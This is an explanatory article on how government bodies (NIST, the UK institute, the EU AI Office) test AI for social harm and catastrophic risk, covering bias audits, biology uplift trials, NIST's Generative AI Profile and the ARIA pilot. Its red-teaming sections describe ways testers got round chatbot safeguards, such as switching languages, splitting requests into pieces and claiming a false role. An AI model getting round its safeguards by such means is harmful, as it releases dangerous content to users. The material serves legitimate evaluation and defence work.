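# How government AI evaluation bodies combined tests for social harm and tests for catastrophic risk

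## Two ways of testing AI for harm, and the public bodies that took them up

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system does, or of what people can do with it. Since 2023, public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have run such tests or set the terms for how companies run them. Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

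The officials and scientists involved drew on two research traditions. Harm-centred evaluation tests for harm to people from AI in ordinary use, such as discrimination, false information or loss of privacy. Catastrophic-risk evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to mass harm through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

### A test of unequal treatment

Labour economists have long tested employers with invented job applicants. In the best-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out identical résumés under different names, some typical of White Americans and some of Black Americans. The résumés with White-sounding names got more callbacks, and only the names could explain the difference. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to AI. The researchers gave LLMs identical résumés under men's and women's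 names and asked, among other things, how qualified each candidate was.

An LLM can read far more résumés than any employer, so these audits have become very large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) started from 6,006 real job postings. For each posting, the researchers invented four pairs of candidates, each with one Black and one White candidate, for a total of 24,024 pairs. They drew schools and past employers from databases matched to the posting's area and industry, so that the candidates would look like plausible local applicants. LLMs then evaluated the profiles, and the researchers measured the gap between the two candidates in a pair across thousands of pairs. They also varied gender along with race, so they could compare men and women within each race. A test that varied only race could miss a penalty that falls only on Black women.

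Audits of this type have found different patterns of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which applies the name-swap method to medicine, reviews several earlier ones. In one, covering 42 prompt templates, LLMs gave Black women the least advantageous advice of any group. In another, with 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. In a third, hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt.

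Tests for social harm concern the people a system sorts or advises, such as job applicants, patients and borrowers, some of whom may already be disadvantaged. The evidence is statistical, because a single answer that looks unfair could be due to chance, but it does not require a forecast about future models. The experimental design comes from economics, and discrimination law is much of the reason for running the tests. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

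### A test of uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. Most uplift studies stem from the worry that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through work that used to require an expert, such as making a virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The stand-in virus was a modified adeno-associated virus of the type researchers use in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with LLMs blocked. The other 77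 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. All participants had a goal for each task, a full laboratory and an inventory that included reagents they didn't need, but no protocol. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used an LLM.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. These results show no sign of uplift, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with LLMs cutting a novice's chances to a quarter as with LLMs more than doubling them.

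Partial progress is more informative. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the LLM group got through. In cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive through several generations, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a model they had not planned in advance, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The sensible reading is a modest benefit, quite possibly real, from models that developers have since surpassed. (Both groups, incidentally, rated YouTube the most helpful resource.)

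This kind of test concerns harm to the general public, most of whom will never use the system. The harm has not happened, and testers may not cause it, so they have to gather evidence from harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Hong and colleagues measured laboratory skill, but not whether a novice would want to make a weapon or could get the materials, and estimating the probability of catastrophe from their results remains a matter of argument. The design comes from medicine, where drug trials routinely use random assignment, blind assessment and a plan registered in advance. The choice of tasks comes from biosecurity, the field concerned with keeping dangerous organisms from people who would misuse them.

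It is debatable how much anyone knew about such risks when governments began testing. *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US President, called the evidence for catastrophic risk "largely speculative" for the time being. The committee relied on statements by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. It wrote nearly two years before the laboratory trial came out, so its judgment applies only to the evidence available in 2024.

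### Shared methods

The hiring audit and the laboratory trial share a basic design. In both, researchers vary one thing, a name in the audit and access to an LLM in the trial, while holding everything else fixed, and look at how the results change. Other methods used in the two kinds of testing are also similar.

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or break its rules. They may try to get a chatbot to produce racial abuse or instructions for making a nerve agent, and the same phrasing tricks often work for both. Neither tradition had a settled method when governments took up red teaming. In 2024, NAIAC found no consensus on best practice and no standards for documenting or disclosing the results.

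Both traditions also include people in their tests, because testers cannot tell from a model's answers what a person will do with them. Sociotechnical testing examines a system together with its users and the setting in which they use it, rather than the model alone. In field testing, which is one form of it, ordinary users work with a system under realistic conditions while testers record what happens. An uplift trial is stricter, since it needs a control group and tasks that someone can score.

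Another concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality, or construct, that it claims to measure, such as fairness or reliability. In a hiring audit, the construct is unequal treatment by race, and a name is only one possible proxy for race. Dialect is another. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a system as fair based on one list of names.

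Two studies of LLM uplift published in February 2026 had different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, which some worked on for up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four task sets that experts had also done, novices with LLMs beat the experts, who had the internet but no LLM. The laboratory study by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion.

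The two findings do not contradict each other, because the tasks required different abilities. Hong and colleagues say that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, do not measure the hands-on skill needed to carry out a protocol. Someone who read only the computer study would think novices were close to expert level, while someone who read only the laboratory study might conclude that chatbots hardly matter. Testing the models without human users would have given yet another result, since Zhang found that LLMs working alone often did better than the novices using them.

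### What deserves measuring

Researchers who agree on how to test AI systems can still disagree about which harms deserve the most effort. Those in the harm-centred tradition can point to people whom AI systems affect now, and can ask why public money should go to events that nobody has observed. Those who focus on catastrophic risk answer that a government that waits for direct evidence of an AI-assisted epidemic will not have it until one has begun. More data on either kind of harm will not resolve this, because they disagree about how to weigh a frequent, measurable harm against a rare and enormous one.

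NAIAC counted both bias and weapons under "AI safety" and advised the new US institute against concentrating on any single type of risk. It gave the example of self-driving cars that fail to recognise pedestrians with darker skin. It also cited a survey by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) looked at what a system can do, not at how people interact with it or how it affects society. The survey shows that sociotechnical tests were scarce when public bodies entered the field. It does not show that tests for catastrophic risk were common, because capability tests include many ordinary ones, such as whether a model does arithmetic correctly.

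For a while, NIST, the American standards agency, did both kinds of work under one presidential order. It launched ARIA, a programme of sociotechnical testing, on 28 May 2024. On 26 July it issued draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks. Whether a body keeps doing both depends a good deal on its remit, the risks it has an official duty to examine.

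### Four bodies and their powers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency, has set standards for measurement and technology since 1901, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). It also writes voluntary guidance on AI for companies.

The US institute is a small unit inside NIST that began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's current description of it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it focuses on.

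The British government also founded its institute in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too tests by agreement. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a statement to Parliament by the then technology secretary, describes how the government works with the companies to carry out tests.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

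The bodies differ greatly in legal power. NIST cannot penalise a company for ignoring its guidance. The two institutes need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, although anyone can test a model once it is public. The American arrangement dates from the Biden administration, when leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with the new institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The AI Act gives the Commission, and through it the AI Office, the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for those fines. An institute that loses a developer's goodwill can lose early access to that developer's models. The AI Office does not face that risk, but it can act only on what the Act covers.

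Several of these bodies have changed their names, as has the consortium of companies and other organisations that NIST assembled in 2024 to support the US institute. NIST (2025) announced the US institute's first name change. The date of the second is less certain, but the new name appears in CNA's 12 October 2026 report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

| Date | Place | Founding or renaming |
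|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | US | NIST launches the US AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | UK | The government founds the AI Safety Institute |
| January 2024 | EU | The European Commission decides to establish the AI Office |
| 2024 | US | NIST launches the AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| February 2025 | UK | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
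| May 2026 | US | The consortium becomes the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| Autumn 2026 | US | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

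## NIST's Generative AI Profile: twelve risks in one document

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) in January 2023, ten months before the US institute existed. Congress had called for such a framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It is voluntary and applies to every industry. It describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", because human behaviour and the social setting affect what a system does. Harm-centred evaluation takes the same view, but the framework also includes risks of low probability and high impact, so it accommodated both traditions.

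The framework has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it will accept. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it chooses and runs tests for the risks it has mapped. Under "manage", it uses the results to decide whether to reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, avoid it or accept it. Governing is continuous, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. NIST divided each function into numbered subcategories, such as Measure 2.11, the evaluation of fairness and bias.

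A profile adapts this scheme to one setting or technology. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to write one for generative AI. NIST issued a draft in April 2024 and the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, or "the Profile"), on 26 July 2024. The Profile lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions, according to NIST's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. Each action has a code and one or more tags. For example, MS-2.11-002 is the second action under Measure 2.11 and is tagged as addressing harmful bias and hateful content.

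### The twelve risks

NIST did not sort the risks into the two traditions, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

| Risk | What it covers | Nearest tradition |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Catastrophic-risk |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence, also known as hallucination | Harm-centred |
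| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | Harm-centred |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data, including what a model infers about someone | Harm-centred |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the energy and other resources that AI consumes | Neither |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output | Harm-centred |
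| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unjustified aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it | Harm-centred |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content at scale, whether or not anyone intends to deceive | Harm-centred |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Partly each |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets | Neither |
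| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse imagery of children and intimate images of adults without their consent | Harm-centred |
| Value chain and component integration | Problems with data, models or software from other suppliers, which may be hard to trace | Neither |

Only the weapons entry belongs entirely to the catastrophic-risk tradition. The information security entry covers large cyberattacks, which belong to that tradition, as well as ordinary phishing emails, which don't.

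Environmental damage fits neither tradition because much of it comes from building and running a model, regardless of how people use it. NIST cited an estimate that training one LLM can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights across the United States. Testers could miss this harm entirely if they studied only the model's answers. The intellectual property entry concerns the owners of protected material. The value-chain entry describes how faults get into a system, and those faults could then cause almost any of the other harms.

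In a footnote, NIST suggested another way to group the risks, partly taken from a UK-backed international report on AI safety: malfunction, misuse by humans, and effects on society. Bias and confabulation count as malfunctions, weapons and abusive imagery count as misuse, and privacy appears under all three headings. Because this grouping is by cause, it puts a terrorist who wants a nerve agent in the same category as someone who fakes intimate pictures of a former partner. The harm-centred and catastrophic-risk traditions differ more over the scale of a harm and whether anyone has observed it yet than over its cause.

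NIST included only risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. The profile therefore has no entry for loss of human control, a central concern of the catastrophic-risk tradition. It also has no entry for jobs. Jessica Newman, who directed an AI security programme at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, complained to the news site Tech Policy Press that NIST had ignored requests from numerous groups for a category on work and the labour market (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). She still thought the final version was clearer than the draft, and welcomed the addition of threat modelling, in which an organisation works out in advance who might attack or misuse a system and how.

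### From biological weapons to a test

The weapons entry is mostly about future risk. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, and NIST's concern was that an LLM could analyse and combine it for someone without scientific training. The research it cited, including work by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, had found that LLMs gave minimal help beyond a search engine. NIST also pointed out that making a biological or chemical agent takes expertise, materials and infrastructure. A chatbot could therefore help would-be attackers a great deal if they mainly lack information, but it might help much less if they lack laboratory skill. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later examined part of this question.

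The entry also covers biological and chemical design tools, specialised systems trained on scientific data. NIST thought they might help people design new harmful agents in ways that a text-based LLM could not. It recommended monitoring what AI tools can contribute to weapons planning and which data and tools a system can access.

To measure this, a developer would start with action GV-1.3-003. Before building a highly capable model, the developer would write a test plan and decide how to respond to the results, then check periodically for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities. Under MS-2.6-006, it would verify that the system properly handles queries that could lead to the creation of weapons. Under MS-2.6-007, it would regularly test whether people can get around the safety measures. Two other actions recommend bringing in national security professionals and having a plan to halt development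 or deployment if the risk is unacceptable.

These steps would show whether a model has dangerous knowledge and how well its safeguards hold, but not how much uplift it gives. A model might answer a forbidden question with nothing that a search engine couldn't supply, or refuse every test question and still help a user who splits a request into innocent-looking pieces. NIST compared LLMs with a search engine when it reviewed the evidence, but none of its actions on weapons spells out such a comparison. A reader could put one together from the appendix, where NIST mentions randomised experiments with users. NIST also sets no pass mark, so two developers could follow the same advice and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

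### From harmful bias to a test

For bias, NIST could draw on failures researchers had already observed. Image generators asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges showed too few women, members of racial minorities and people with disabilities. Some still produced stereotyped pictures when users specifically asked for something else. LLMs may also work worse in some dialects or in languages other than English. People who trust a system that performs poorly for their group could end up worse off than if they had used no AI.

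Action MS-2.11-001 names specific test sets, including Winogender Schemas, which uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. The idea is the same as swapping the names on a résumé. NIST told organisations to document the weaknesses of any such test, including the possibility that the questions were in a model's training data.

The next action, MS-2.11-002, covers methods beyond test sets. An organisation can run field tests with members of particular groups to estimate how often they would encounter biased content. It can also red-team the system with prompts that give very little context, such as "leader" or "bad guys", to see what kind of person appears in the output. In a live service, staff can sample traffic and label denigrating content by hand.

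Where AI feeds into a decision with a clear outcome, NIST listed several statistical measures of fairness. Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to shortlist job applicants. Let S = 1 mean that an applicant makes the shortlist, Q = 1 that the applicant is qualified, and G the applicant's group, a or b. Three of the measures are then:

- Demographic parity: P(S = 1 | G = a) = P(S = 1 | G = b). The same share of each group makes the shortlist.
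- Equal opportunity: P(S = 1 | Q = 1, G = a) = P(S = 1 | Q = 1, G = b). Qualified applicants have the same chance in each group.
- Equalized odds: the same equality holds for Q = 1 and for Q = 0. Unqualified applicants also have the same chance of getting through by mistake.

These measures can conflict. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 40 of 100 in the other, a shortlist of all the qualified applicants and no one else satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. It fails demographic parity because it includes 60% of one group and 40% of the other. NIST advised organisations to apply such measures where appropriate but did not choose among them. The choice depends on the employer's moral and legal obligations to applicants, which no test can determine.

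The need for a baseline complicates both bias tests and weapons tests. The Profile acknowledges in a footnote that people may disagree about when a difference between groups counts as harm, because they use different baselines. NIST therefore chose examples in which AI leaves someone worse off than they would be without it. For weapons, NIST used a search engine as the baseline.

NIST also addressed construct validity in action MS-2.13-001, under which organisations estimate the error in their metrics and demonstrate that each one is valid. NIST tagged this action with confabulation, information integrity and harmful bias but not weapons, although the contrast between Zhang's results and those of Hong and colleagues shows that the same problem arises in weapons tests. The bias entry leads to much more concrete tests than the weapons entry, probably because researchers had spent longer building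 bias tests.

### A list without a ranking

NIST defined risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It gave no estimates of either, so it could not rank the twelve risks by this definition. It listed them alphabetically, which is why CBRN weapons come first.

NIST left each organisation to rank the risks itself. It suggested allocating resources by severity and likelihood, and under Measure 1.1, measurement should start with the most significant risks. Action GV-1.3-005 is to maintain an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, though its only tag is harmful bias.

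The number of actions per risk largely reflects how NIST prepared the document, rather than a ranking of the risks. About 70 actions are tagged for information integrity, more than 50 for harmful bias and about 30 for weapons. NIST's public working group concentrated on four topics, including content provenance, the tracing of where a text or image came from. Most of the advice on provenance carries the information-integrity tag. Counting also gives every action equal weight, though a single action to halt a dangerous model could matter more than a dozen about watermarks.

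The lack of a ranking makes sense for many users, because their priorities differ. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on another company's model has good reason to start with privacy, bias and false answers, while the developer of the underlying model has to think about weapons. The Profile is less useful to a public body with a fixed budget that must choose between a bias study and a biology study, because it lists both risks and gives no reason to prefer one.

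NIST has set priorities in a narrower field. Its preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, issued in December 2025, gives each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. Those levels help an organisation plan its security work, which is a different kind of problem from deciding whether discrimination or epidemics should rank higher.

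### The misuse draft issued the same day

On the day NIST released the Profile, the US institute published its first draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). A foundation model is a general model on which companies build many products, and "dual-use" means that people can use it for good or for harm. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which leads the agency's work on the framework, was responsible for the Profile, so separate parts of NIST had produced documents on overlapping risks.

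The draft is for companies that develop foundation models, whereas much of the Profile also applies to those that only use them. The draft covers deliberate harm to individuals, public safety and national security, so it leaves out biased hiring advice and invented court cases, which are usually unintentional. The harms it covers need not be catastrophic. NIST's examples of what the practices could help prevent include biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

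The draft is also structured differently, around seven objectives, listed by Miller, that roughly follow the life of a model. A developer first anticipates how people might misuse the model and plans how to manage that risk. It then guards against theft of the model, measures the risk of misuse and makes sure the risk is under control before release. Afterwards it collects and responds to information about actual misuse and publishes an appropriate account of the risk. The Profile has some of the same steps, but they are scattered among 200 actions on twelve subjects, whereas the draft gives the developer an order to follow and a decision to make before release. Like the Profile, the draft was voluntary.

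### Red teamers try out the Profile

Three months later, red teamers used the Profile to test real products at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security held in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26 October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of the exercise. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran it with what the paper calls an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

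The organisers wanted to find weaknesses in the systems and to see how useful the Profile was as a guide for finding them. They chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online ARIA exercise with 457 enrolled participants. The Decoder, relying on WIRED's reporting, puts attendance at around 40 researchers. It isn't clear why the figures differ.

Four companies had submitted systems: Meta's LLM Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Two teams of testers tried to make these systems misbehave under six risk categories, then assessed how well each category had worked as a guide.

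According to The Decoder, testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. One model gave out prohibited extremist information when testers wrote in certain languages other than English. Testers also got systems to disclose personal data or help with cyberattacks. The failures included both everyday harms and harms relevant to national security.

Capable testers found 139 weaknesses in two days. Calculating a failure rate from that count would also require the number of attempts and a rule for when two similar attacks count as one. The four systems did very different jobs, so the count can't be used to tell which was safest.

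Some of the Profile's categories were reportedly too vague to apply in practice, and this result may have been more useful to NIST. Human-AI configuration shows how a category can be too vague. It includes emotional entanglement, which develops between a person and a system over time, so a tester who gets one affectionate reply from a chatbot can hardly tell whether it counts. Kennedy and colleagues describe a similar criticism of risk lists, that they are too general for most red teaming because norms and values differ between settings.

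More precise wording would solve only part of this problem. For *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. One question they raise is who gets to define problematic behaviour by a model. Someone has to decide what counts as "degrading content", for example, and a demographically varied team of testers may well disagree.

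The organisers completed a report, but NIST never published it. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government now cared more about AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden.

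That last remark makes a purely partisan explanation less likely. The timing fits the sources' account, since the presidential election came less than two weeks after the exercise, but the sources are anonymous and no official has confirmed their version. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, according to The Decoder. The paper by Kennedy and colleagues, published a year after the event, describes the exercise's design but not the individual failures.

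### The order to revise the framework

On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a set of policies to speed up AI development in the United States. The Plan tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, as NIST states in a notice on its website. (The Decoder noted that the same Plan called for red teaming much like the exercise whose results had stayed unpublished.)

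The instruction mentions the framework but not the Profile. If NIST applied it to the Profile, it would affect at least the entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, but not the one on weapons.

The case for the change is that a federal standards agency should not take sides on contested social questions. Particle.news' *White House Advances AI Action Plan Into Implementation Phase* reports that executive orders connected with the Plan require ideological neutrality in AI systems with federal support. On this view, an official who labels a statement misinformation is deciding which opinions are acceptable. Supporters could add that climate effects are a poor subject for a measurement agency, since NIST conceded that there was no agreed method for estimating the environmental impact of generative AI.

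This argument has some force for disputed political claims, but much less for a chatbot that gets a patient's records wrong, which NIST also counts as "misinformation". Testing for unequal treatment does not depend on support for diversity programmes either. An employer whose software marks down Black applicants may be breaking discrimination law regardless of the framework, and would have less help in finding the problem if the framework did not mention bias. But NIST never estimated how likely or how serious any of the twelve risks was, so critics of the change cannot use its work to show how much harm a deletion would do.

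On 13 February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure and functions. *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that they valued the framework as a "common language" and said companies had invested heavily in using it. They accepted that "targeted modifications" were coming. Their letter is good evidence that companies use the framework, but it is not a defence of the passages on misinformation, DEI or climate, which NIST could delete while leaving all four functions intact.

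In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction, NIST's notice still described a new version as in progress. The agency's November 2025 report on its ARIA pilot cites the original 2024 Profile, and in June 2026 the Profile was still on NIST's main page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*. That page also announces a planned profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, for which NIST released a concept note in April 2026.

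NIST still plans to work on bias. When the agency renamed its AI consortium in 2026, it set up six task groups, including one on bias and the limitations of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

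## ARIA: NIST's tests of what happens when people use AI

Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is a NIST programme that tests AI applications with people. An application is a finished service, such as a meal-planning chatbot, and the LLM is only one part of it. NIST wanted ARIA to supply methods for the "measure" function of its AI Risk Management Framework. In its May 2024 announcement, NIST said the programme would help people determine whether an AI technology was valid, reliable, safe, secure, private and fair in use. It also said the results would support testing by the new US institute. The team combined computer science with linguistics, psychology and social science, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*.

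*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for involving people in tests of AI. A false answer does harm only if a user sees it, believes it and acts on it, and a fixed set of test questions covers none of those steps. Companies gather data on how customers use their products but rarely release it for research. As a compromise, ARIA has people use an application for a realistic purpose while researchers control the conditions and keep the transcripts.

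NIST began with a small pilot, ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues published in November 2025 as NIST AI 700-2. NIST treats ARIA as research and does not certify the applications or set a pass mark.

### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

NIST used proxies, which are harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, because it did not want volunteers extracting real personal data or instructions for a weapon from a chatbot. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes this as removing the "what" of a risk and keeping the "how". The pilot had three such scenarios.

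| Scenario | What the application should do | What it must not do | Risk the scenario represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a television series | Reveal parts of the plot that the user wants to avoid | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest recipes and meal plans | Ignore the user's allergies, diet or preferences | Harmful bias, or worse performance for some groups |
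| Pathfinder | Plan a journey | Confidently give false travel information | Confabulation |

The first scenario covers risks from both traditions, since the same test represents both a breach of someone's privacy and help with a biological weapon. In an earlier version of the plan, *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) gave "dangerous biological materials" as their example of what a spoiler represents. By August the examples were private data, intellectual property and dangerous materials.

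For each scenario, NIST wrote lists of permitted and prohibited outcomes, and developers built their applications to comply. An application could violate these guardrails by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. Without the rule against withholding, a chatbot could avoid spoiling television plots by refusing to discuss television, which would make it useless.

### Three levels of testing

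Developers gave NIST access to their applications over the internet. Testers used a common interface that hid which application they were talking to. NIST tested at three levels.

Model testing uses scripted prompts with no human user. The TV script, which NIST published with the pilot results, is about the sitcom *Friends*. It contains an instruction to avoid spoilers beyond episode 22 of season 4, followed by questions about the love interests of the characters Chandler and Monica. They get together just after that point, so the application has to remember the limit and leave out the most obvious answer. The Meal Planner script has eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests for versions suitable for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. One prompt is a request for the food to be as raw as possible, which tests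 whether the application will follow a preference that could cause food poisoning.

Red teamers might try to get a recipe with a forbidden ingredient, or driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards they report how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort it took. The October 2024 exercise produced a count of 139 weaknesses without the number of attempts. ARIA's reports include that number, but the attackers judge their own success.

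Field testers first chat about any topic they like, then work through the scenarios with their own wishes in mind. In a questionnaire, they rate the information on seven-point scales, for example from inaccurate to accurate, and say whether they trust the application. They also say how likely they are to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip. Their answers give some evidence about whether people would act on a bad answer, the last step towards harm, though people don't always do what they say they will.

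In the June draft, Schwartz and colleagues planned to compare what field testers noticed with what trained assessors found in the same conversations. This is a good idea because a falsehood that nobody notices may do more damage than an obvious one.

Everyone in the pilot's field tests used an AI application, so there was no control group. The results can show that a travel planner gave someone a false train time, but not whether that person would have done better with a search engine. NIST expected hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once the programme was fully operational, but far fewer in the pilot.

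### What a proxy can and cannot show

NIST has long used proxies. Since 1996 it has evaluated speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices, using recordings of telephone conversations instead of tests inside banks or call centres. According to Schwartz and colleagues, this work advanced the technology behind banking by voice and the detection of fraud in call centres.

A proxy can test a general ability, such as keeping to a rule through a long conversation with someone trying to get around it. If a chatbot reveals how a TV series ends because the tester claims to be the scriptwriter, the developer has good reason to doubt that other rules enforced the same way will hold. Researchers can also repeat the test on many systems and publish the conversations without helping anyone do harm.

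Spoiler tests are much weaker evidence about weapons risks. Developers put special effort into handling dangerous requests, including classifiers like the ones switched off for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, whereas the spoiler guardrail exists because NIST asked for it. An application could leak plots and still protect weapons information, or the reverse. Viewers also choose which spoilers to avoid, while weapons safeguards have to withstand a user who wants the information. TV Spoilers can test a safeguard but not uplift, because a spoiler does its damage as soon as someone reads it, whereas a recipe for a pathogen is useful only if it is accurate and the reader can carry it out.

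Meal plans are a weak proxy for discrimination. An application that puts peanuts in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy has ignored an explicit request. In a hiring audit, nobody tells the model to consider race, and the bias comes from what it infers from a name. Discrimination is also a difference between groups, which an overall error rate can hide. Suppose one meal planner gets 20% of both vegetarian and halal requests wrong, while a second gets 5% of vegetarian requests and 35% of halal requests wrong. If the two kinds of request are equally common, both planners have an error rate of 20%, but only the second treats the groups differently.

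NIST originally intended to look for such differences. The June draft said researchers would collect field testers' demographic details and ask whether exposure to AI-generated information differed between groups. The list in the August plan omits that question, and the questionnaires in the pilot report contain no demographic questions. Schwartz and colleagues still mentioned statistical tests for group differences in December. The omission from the August plan came five months before the change of government, so the new administration cannot have caused it.

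Pathfinder is the strongest of the three because false travel advice, such as an invented ferry, is a real case of confabulation. It is uncertain how far the result extends to other subjects, such as drug doses.

NIST knew it had not yet validated the proxies and planned to do so in each round of ARIA. A direct method would be to test the same applications on the proxy and, under secure conditions, on the real risk, then check whether the scores correlate. Seven applications would be too few to establish a correlation with any confidence.

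### How annotators judged the conversations

Seven trained annotators assessed the pilot's 508 dialogues. Four of them assessed risk by deciding whether an application had violated its guardrails. They had reference material, because judging whether a chatbot has spoiled a series requires knowing the plot. NIST didn't tell them whether a dialogue came from a script, a red teamer or a field tester, though an attack is often easy to recognise.

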